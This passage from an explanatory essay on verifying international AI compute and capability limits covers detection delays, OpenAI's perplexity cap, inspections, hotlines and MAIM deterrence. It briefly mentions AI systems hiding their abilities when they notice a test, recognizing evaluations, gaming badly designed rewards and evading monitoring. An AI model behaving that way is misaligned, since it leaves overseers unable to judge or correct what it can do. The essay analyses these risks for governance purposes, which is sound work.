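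The rival can avoid this mistake by asking what a response would prevent. After the first step, a rival that expected nine more would compare the 0.3 with the 0.9 still to come, and respond. After seven steps, it has only 0.3 left to protect, unless a response can undo the earlier steps, which is unlikely once the violator has copied the models. The case for responding is therefore strongest at the beginning, when the rival has the least evidence that the steps are part of a plan.

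Schelling also explained why some limits last better than others. Two armies can easily recognize a rule of "no gas", but under a rule of "some gas" they would argue about how much, where and against whom. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is like "no gas". A limit of 10^26 operations is exact, but nothing special happens to a model at that number, so a small excess looks harmless.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

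A compute limit can also lose its meaning without anyone breaking it. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind combined many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and used it to estimate how fast algorithms improve. By their estimate, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ 6^t

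| When | Operations needed for the same result | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 290 days |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 48 days |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 days |

A site with 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. In two years, about 280 H100s could produce the same result in 290 days, so there would be less physical evidence as well as less computation. A much lower limit only delays this. Under the limit of 10^24 operations that MIRI's researchers proposed, a developer could still get the result that takes 10^26 operations today after about 2.6 years.

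The rate is uncertain, and this estimate is higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. If the true rate were threefold, the lower limit would last about 4.2 years. The formula describes how little compute developers need to repeat an existing result, but new capabilities may still need more.

Anthropic's recent models show how much a company can do below such a limit. In March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count as a 10^26-operation model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note published by Willison (2025). In a reply to OpenAI's proposal for a different kind of limit, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has now disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan, 2026). *Anthropic Publishes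 Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that some of these models advanced the frontier.

An international limit of 10^26 would therefore have allowed most of them. California's SB 53 uses the same number, so the law would not cover a company that kept every model below it, however capable the models were. Kaplan's disclosure also showed that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute used to train Claude, so a rival investigating Anthropic with their figures might have wrongly accused it of exceeding the limit.

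Daley, in War on the Rocks, distinguishes this problem from hidden data centers. Better sensors can help find a secret cluster, but they can't detect a violation when a lawful training run produces a dangerous model.

### Why tests recognize a capability late

A red line on capability would cover such a model, but only if somebody noticed what it could do. Passing a test shows that a model has at least that much ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks the ability, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out.

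Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, turn this into a mathematical model. They place all dangerous capabilities on one scale, from mild to severe, and take the highest level that any test has demonstrated as the estimate of how dangerous an AI system is. A system can't pass a test that is beyond its ability, so the estimate may be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive all along the scale:

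chance of detecting a crossing = 1 − e^(−sensitivity × distance past the line)

A system exactly at the line is at zero distance from it, so the chance of detection is also zero. That chance rises only as the system becomes more dangerous. The values below are illustrative.

| Distance past the line | Sensitivity of 0.5 per point | Sensitivity of 0.1 per point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | 0% |
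| 1 point | 39% | 10% |
| 2 points | 63% | 18% |
| 6 points | 95% | 45% |

If AI systems gained one point a month, even the better tests would need six months to reach a 95% chance of detection. Their estimate would also be too low by two points on average, compared with ten for the poorer tests.

Bova and colleagues attribute low sensitivity to uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and competition between companies. They recommend building some tests just above the level systems have already shown and others for much more severe dangers. The nearby tests keep the estimate current, while the others limit how far a system can go before anyone notices.

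Their model leaves out false alarms, which real tests can produce, for instance when a system has already seen the questions. It may still overestimate the chance of detection, because a system that hides its abilities when it notices a test would make the tests least sensitive where the danger is greatest.

Tests can also become too easy to measure the strongest models. Scores on MMLU, a widely used set of questions, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating, and the test can no longer show which of two strong models is better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the most METR could measure without new tasks. That result would not have shown whether the model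 had crossed a red line set at 24 hours. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, has warned that capability tests are not on track to do what policies like these expect of them.

Anthropic may already have gradually crossed one of its own lines, the threshold in its safety policy for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In an assessment published in November 2026, based on internal data and staff interviews, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work on AI research probably explained most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said the threshold looked as if it had already been crossed.

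Much of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had kept inside the company, so someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that the pace was mostly unchanged. Anthropic also redacted a lot of METR's report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

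Under its version of this line, OpenAI could not confirm a crossing until months after it began, because the policy quoted in the first section applies only if AI sustains a fivefold faster pace for several months.

### How far AI advances during a dispute

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would take, and counts a task length as within reach if the AI succeeds half the time. Over a year, this rate gives about a tenfold increase:

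2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

| Length of dispute | Growth in task length | Fall in compute needed for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 6 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 36 times |

Even one year is long enough for a disputed model to become unimportant. By the time an international body ruled that a state had crossed the line, the state might have several stronger models, and its rivals might have lawfully passed the same level. Governments needed four to six years to settle the disputes over al-Kibar and Krasnoyarsk, but METR's trend in task length should not be extended that far. METR's tasks are largely about software, and danger doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to task length.

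### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that doesn't depend on counting operations or identifying each dangerous capability. Developers usually build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, in a huge collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it gets rewards for completing tasks well. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss:

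loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A lower loss means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

That small improvement came with enormous changes in ability. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, while a recent model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. A limit on loss could therefore make companies stop before anyone knew what the next danger was.

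Pachocki wants companies to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, supported the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on compute, which is that better pretraining methods can't weaken it unnoticed. If a better method makes a model stronger, the model's loss falls even though training used no more chips.

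Kaplan's main objection is that a limit on loss ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. Faisal reports the figures he used, which compare OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
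| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do, not an upper one, so it has the same weakness as capability tests. OpenAI's graph supports this. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

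Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach an AI agent to maximize its score or pursue the wrong goals. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behavior have been lower for its bigger models, falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledges that newer models are also better at recognizing tests, so the lower scores are weak evidence that bigger models are safer.

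Companies could also manipulate the measurement. They normally want their models to do well on a benchmark, but this limit would give them a reason to make a model look worse. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the deliberately silly example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors who could read the training code and data would catch obvious tricks. But if a company trained its model for a goal other than predicting the next token, it might be unclear whether the company was cheating.

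Comparing companies is difficult too, since they use different data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft showed that it is possible with cooperation when it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, using the same tokens, and reported a loss of 0.819. But outsiders can't repeat the test because the data comes from OpenAI's private code. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

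Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance. One of their biggest worries is that companies would keep discovering better methods that they weren't yet allowed to use. A company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict research on such methods as well.

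Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies. Using several measures would cover more of what matters, but it could make small violations easier to excuse, because a company that exceeded the limit on one measure could point to its results on the others. The parties would need to agree in advance whether exceeding any one limit counts as a violation.

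### Warning bands, revisions and deadlines

Since tests detect a crossing late, an agreement could set a warning level below the red line. The model by Bova and colleagues suggests that, with a test sensitivity of 0.5 per point, the warning level would have to be six points below the red line for testers to have a 95% chance of detecting that a system has passed the first level before it reaches the second. With a sensitivity of 0.1, the gap would have to be 30 points. Poor tests therefore require a much wider band, which restricts much more harmless work.

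A warning level is useful only if passing it has consequences. Otherwise a violator can pass it and keep going, like Schelling's child at the river bank. The consequences can be mild, such as more frequent tests or a duty to report, so they require little proof. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would take this approach. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, the bill would make companies report an unreleased model that had shown, without prompting, that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. Fist and colleagues also recommend deciding beforehand what level of automated research would be dangerous. Governments would give a company that passed this level reasons to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

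Time can also serve as a buffer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei includes speed limits among the five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One possibility, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, is to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. The model's ability would stay the same during the wait while testers improved their methods, giving them a better chance of recognizing a dangerous capability before the company built on it. The wait would not help if the company had wrongly judged the model too weak for the rule to apply.

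The obvious remedy for a compute limit is to lower it on a schedule. A schedule that assumed sixfold progress per year would reduce a limit of 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. That limit would be four times stricter than necessary if the true rate were threefold, and almost three times too loose if it were tenfold. Experts would therefore have to correct the schedule regularly, perhaps every six months. It would be safer to let each reduction take effect unless a large majority voted against it, because a state that benefited from the old limit could otherwise block every change. Each reduction would also make violations harder to detect.

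An agreement could address salami tactics more directly by adding up all the computation that went into a model, including reinforcement learning and any earlier model it was built from. Four stages of 3 × 10^25 operations would then count as 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the limit, though each stage is far below it. SB 53 already counts later training this way. The rule would not catch a developer who trained a new model on another model's answers, unless the computation behind those answers counted too.

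The parties could also keep a record of small breaches, much as many countries put penalty points on a driving license and take the license away after several offenses within a few years. In the earlier example, a rule that three breaches trigger a response would stop the violator after three steps instead of ten. The violator would also know this in advance, which matters because the rival's main problem was that each step looked too small to act on.

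Such a record can make weak evidence more useful. Suppose investigators have found ten possible breaches and each has a 50% chance of being real. They can't prove any particular one, but if the ten are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least three are real. The 95% figure doesn't hold if one faulty sensor produced all ten.

Finally, an agreement could set deadlines for explanations. If an accused government had 30 days to answer, the length of task AI can complete would grow only about 1.2-fold before the next stage, compared with tenfold over a year of exchanging letters. Failing to answer would itself be a breach, and an easy one to prove. A government could still meet the deadline with a false explanation, like the Soviet Union's claim that infected meat caused the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. The agreement would therefore also need to give inspectors an automatic right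 to visit the site if they can't confirm the explanation within a fixed number of days.

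## What can governments do in a crisis while the facts are unclear?

By now the rival state thinks there is a 72% chance that the unexplained building hides a forbidden training run. If the run has just begun, 100,000 H100s will finish it in 29 days. On the illustrative ladder of proof, 72% is enough to justify an inspection or a temporary pause, but not quite sanctions. The rival can take a mild step first, then decide again based on what it learns.

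| Step | What it can reveal | How fast it works | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | An explanation that investigators can check | Hours to days | Yes |
| Consultation | The reason for an odd activity, and how the other side reads the rule | Days to months | Yes |
| Data exchange | Chip lists, power records and logs, if they are genuine | Days to weeks | No, because nobody can take back a secret |
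| Challenge inspection | Whether undeclared chips are there, and perhaps what they ran | About 5 to 9 days under the chemical weapons rules | Mostly |
| Temporary halt | Little by itself, but it stops the run and preserves records | Hours, once the owner agrees | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Public accusation | Evidence that outsiders hold | At once | Hardly |
| Sanctions | Little | Months | Partly |
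| Sabotage or attack | Little, and it may destroy evidence | Minutes to carry out, perhaps years to prepare | No |

A government can easily ask a rival about a suspicious site in private. It should request details it can check, such as who owns the chips and last month's electricity bill, because a guilty government can say what a building is for as easily as an innocent one. Asking also warns a violator, so the government should photograph the site before and after. Trucks hauling equipment away the next night would be stronger evidence than the written answer.

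### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to handle questions about compliance with their first missile agreements. It met in Geneva at least twice a year, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let either side raise "situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could ask about unusual activity without accusing the other of a violation.

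This worked fairly well in the 1970s. American sensors noticed the Soviets using an air-defense radar to track ballistic missiles, which could have meant they were testing a forbidden defense. The Soviets denied it, but the tracking stopped soon after the Americans brought it up. The Soviets complained in turn about covers over American missile silos, which blocked their satellites' view. The Americans said the covers protected construction work from the weather, and later made them about half the size. In both cases the behavior changed without anyone admitting a violation.

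But the commission couldn't make a government change its behavior. The United States also raised concerns about the Krasnoyarsk radar there, without success. Two sessions a year would be far too few for AI, because a 29-day training run could start and finish between them. An AI commission would need permanent staff who could meet within a day.

Such staff could also exchange data routinely, which makes a false figure harder to sustain. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia sent each other more than 25,000 notifications about their nuclear forces. A country that invented a number had to keep it consistent with all its other numbers and with satellite images. For the unexplained building, a first exchange might cover only the serial numbers of its chips and a month of power readings. That might be enough to show that the building held too few chips to matter.

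### Crisis hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one long message from Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. The next year the two governments opened a direct teleprinter line. They chose text over speech to avoid mistakes in live translation and to give leaders time to think.

A hotline is most useful to a government that is about to do something alarming for an innocent reason. In June 1967, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading toward the ship were going to help it. The Soviets could watch where the aircraft went, so they didn't have to rely on his word alone.

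A hotline also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense ministry declined a call from the US secretary of defense, even though the equipment worked.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel of this kind for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence. China's State Council described a channel for "AI incidents". Neither quoted statement defines an incident. Both governments also announced a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due in November.

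Before the summit, the proposal for a US-China hotline covered warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world and cases in which one side's autonomous system did something the other might mistake for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

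A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen and pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. So far the channel is an agreement in principle, and there is no public sign that anyone has used it.

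Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed somewhat about what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in the United States or China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would have met Triolo's test only if it had reached systems in either country, and it probably would not have met Chan's.

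Triolo also pointed out that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. No hotline could have carried a warning during the about 55 days before OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* likewise doubted that the system would work without private companies, which build and run the models.

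The planned channel would do little to expose a covert project, because it relies on the government whose model caused the trouble to send a warning, and a violator would not send one. The rival government could still use the channel to ask about the building. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before an emergency. The balloon incident supports this, since officials would find it harder to ignore a call on a line they use every week.

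### Challenge inspections

If the answers don't satisfy the rival, it will want to inspect the site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that receives a challenge inspection must give access to the site for the sole purpose of establishing the facts about the suspected violation. The state has a right and a duty to demonstrate its compliance. It may protect sensitive information, for example by covering equipment, switching off screens or limiting inspectors to a random sample of rooms that they pick. If it denies access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the concern in another way.

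The time limits are in an annex to the treaty:

| Stage | Limit |
|---|---|
| Notice to the inspected state | At least 12 hours before the team enters the country |
| Team reaches the edge of the site | Within 36 hours of entering the country |
| Team gets inside | Within 108 hours of entering the country |
| Length of the inspection | Up to 84 hours, unless both sides agree to more |

With the minimum notice, inspectors would enter within five days and could finish three and a half days later. A state can also request a formal explanation, which is due within ten days. If the rival waited for that explanation before requesting an inspection, the training run could be half finished when inspectors entered and nearly two-thirds finished when they left. If it made both requests on the same day, inspectors would enter when the run was about 17% complete.

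The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and no government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since. IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* calls the procedure the treaty's most significant provision. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty but never asked to inspect the suspected sites.

Governments are reluctant to request an inspection for several reasons. Choosing a site may reveal something about the accuser's intelligence. Five days may be long enough to clean up a small chemical laboratory, and a violator could then cite the clean result as proof of innocence. The accused might also demand an inspection in return. Governments can ask questions privately first, and often prefer to. The long disuse of these inspections adds to the reluctance, because the first request would now look like an extraordinary accusation.

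An AI agreement could reduce that last problem by giving each side a fixed number of inspections a year that it could use without stating a suspicion, as nuclear treaties did for declared sites. Some kinds of evidence would also be harder to remove than others. Emptying a hall of 100,000 chips in five days would create a lot of visible traffic, but an operator could delete a model or its logs in minutes. Inspectors would therefore be more likely to prove that undeclared chips existed than to prove what the chips had computed.

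Governments have sometimes skipped the inspection procedure when they thought a matter was urgent. On 14 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in Syria, a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of Barzah as a target. Inspectors from the OPCW, which enforces the convention, had visited the Barzah site in November 2017 and had seen nothing inconsistent with Syria's obligations.

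In theory, a challenge inspection could have begun before the strikes, but Syria might have stalled. A separate OPCW team, sent to investigate the Douma attack, reached Damascus on the day of the strikes and could not visit the site for another week.

### What a refusal shows

The neighbor may refuse to admit inspectors. Suppose that 90% of governments hiding a violation would refuse, but so would 60% of innocent ones, because inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets. By Bayes' rule, a refusal would raise the rival's suspicion only from 72% to 79%.

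If the inspection protected secrets well enough that only 20% of innocent governments would still refuse, the same refusal would raise the estimated probability of guilt to 92%. Protecting secrets therefore also makes a refusal stronger evidence of a violation. These percentages are invented, and a government that wanted a war could choose ones that supported its case.

A government can be evasive even when it is innocent of the particular charge against it. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American investigators concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to believe he might still have weapons of mass destruction, which gave him a reason to be vague about weapons that no longer existed.

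The rival can test which explanation is more likely by proposing less intrusive checks, such as a meter on the building's power supply, inspectors from a neutral country, or access to one hall chosen at random. A government that was only protecting secrets should be able to accept some version of these. If it refused them all, including those that would expose almost nothing, its stated reason would become hard to believe.

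### Halting, accusing and sanctioning

The two governments could agree to switch off the suspected chips while they argue over the facts. The operator would save a checkpoint and resume later with almost no loss, and thermal images could confirm from outside that the building had cooled. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for eight and a half days would cost about $41 million. The accuser could promise to pay that if inspectors found nothing, which would also discourage it from demanding halts without good reason. The halt would not affect any other sites the accuser hadn't found.

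A public accusation can bring in new evidence, as when a Swedish company published its satellite image of the Krasnoyarsk radar. It also makes compromise harder, because the public is then watching both governments. In October 1962, Kennedy kept the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba secret for six days. Several advisers at first favored an air strike, but by the time he spoke publicly, he had settled on a naval blockade, which he could tighten or lift.

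Sanctions would probably come too late to stop the run, since chips already in the building would keep working. A treaty can at least prevent a veto from delaying them. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions came back automatically 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no ally could block them with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China rejected the move. A 30-day wait would still be one day longer than the training run.

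### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage, the last step in the table, could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

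Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it could destroy them all. Rivals would therefore disable the project before either could happen, starting with covert sabotage and escalating to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and, finally, threats against targets unrelated to AI. If every government expected this, none would make a bid for dominance. The three say they are describing a standoff that may soon exist anyway, not advocating attacks. They suggest ways to make it safer, such as agreeing on the order of escalation and allowing inspections.

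The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. Nuclear powers deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state would strike before its rival had attacked anyone.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that China would act forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down:

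0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These are one analyst's judgments, and the claims are not independent, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to retaliate. But the calculation shows how someone can find each step plausible and still think MAIM probably won't work as predicted.

A state can't sabotage a project it hasn't noticed. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can matter as much as hardware. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for that reason. Work spread over many laboratories is also harder to watch, and spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its methods.

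*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. It adds that frontier data centers are too large and hot to hide easily, and that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds the argument about inspections circular, because a state must be able to detect violations before it can credibly threaten to punish them, but under MAIM it would need that threat to secure the inspections that let it detect them.

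**Agreeing on what is dangerous.** The clearest red line that Hendrycks and Khoja offer is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research fully autonomously. MIRI objects that this line comes very late and is vulnerable to salami tactics, meaning a series of steps that are each too small to provoke a response. General improvements that make a model better at programming also make it better at AI research. METR found that Anthropic's progress had already sped up, which suggests that AI development has begun to approach this line without any obvious moment of crossing it.

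Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure must be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. States could also clarify their limits through talks, or through small acts of sabotage that show where they object. This argument is reasonable for events that everyone notices, such as a blackout, but weaker for a gradual trend, because each state can honestly believe it hasn't crossed the line.

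Governments are also far from agreeing on the danger. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that interviews with senior American security experts and leaders found no consensus on what stability would require. One retired general, Jack Shanahan, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end humanity and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. If officials in one country disagree that much, their rivals will struggle to guess what would provoke them.

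MIRI warns that a recursion might take only days or weeks, though Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time to respond. Even with enough time, sabotage might only slow the project. MIRI notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier checkpoint, and that Stuxnet probably affected just 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the MIRI essay describes, the two sides often sabotaged each other and kept going.

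Physical attacks would make a crisis more dangerous and may not solve this problem. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarizes a critique he wrote earlier with RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. They also argue that each side would be watching the other for a moment of danger that nobody could identify, a situation they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

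The RAND critics also argue that a state might as well pursue its project, because it loses the same thing whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. This resembles Iklé's complaint about responses that only restore the earlier balance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, and might choose safer research methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused all talks and fortified its data centers, other states would learn something about its intentions.

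Treating the protection of data centers as evidence of a violation is risky, because an innocent state would also protect its data centers if others were threatening them. Such protection could also make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became secure against cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missiles. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful, since governments could deliberately make their projects easier to see and to sabotage. But a government seems unlikely to agree to that while it distrusts the other side.

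### How a false alarm could start a conflict

Arnold gives a simple example of a mistake. American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud service. Something similar could happen with the unexplained building, even if it is innocent:

1. The rival damages the building's cooling system with a covert cyberattack, intending only to gain time.
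2. The owner's government finds the intrusion. It can't tell whether this is a limited warning or the start of a wider attack.
3. It moves its remaining chips to guarded sites and stops answering questions.
4. The rival takes the secrecy as confirmation and prepares a strike.
5. The owner's government notices the preparations and considers striking first.

At each step, a government is responding to something real, even though the original suspicion was wrong. Arnold thinks that expecting an attack could be enough to make a state attack first, because waiting might mean losing everything.

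A low rate of mistakes can still add up. Suppose that each of two governments has a 10% chance every year of receiving a serious false alarm, and a 10% chance of attacking when it does. Each then has a 1% chance a year of attacking by mistake. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such attack is:

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

If a hotline and quick inspections cut the chance of acting on a false alarm from 10% to 2%, the total would fall to about 4%.

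Mazarr would try to remove the reason for attacking. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment would justify a war. The United States and China could promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and could protect their own well enough that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also from RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favor making the AI industry more resilient over trying to win the race or slow it down. Hendrycks and Khoja would object that if AI suddenly began to improve itself rapidly, a cautious state could fall too far behind to catch up, and nobody can yet rule that out.

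The RAND approach would also complicate verification. Mazarr's ways of protecting data centers include concealing and dispersing them, which from outside would look just like preparing to break a compute limit. A government could declare the dispersed sites to inspectors, but that would reveal their locations to the people most likely to attack them. It would then have to rely on strong buildings, spare capacity and cyber defenses instead of concealment.
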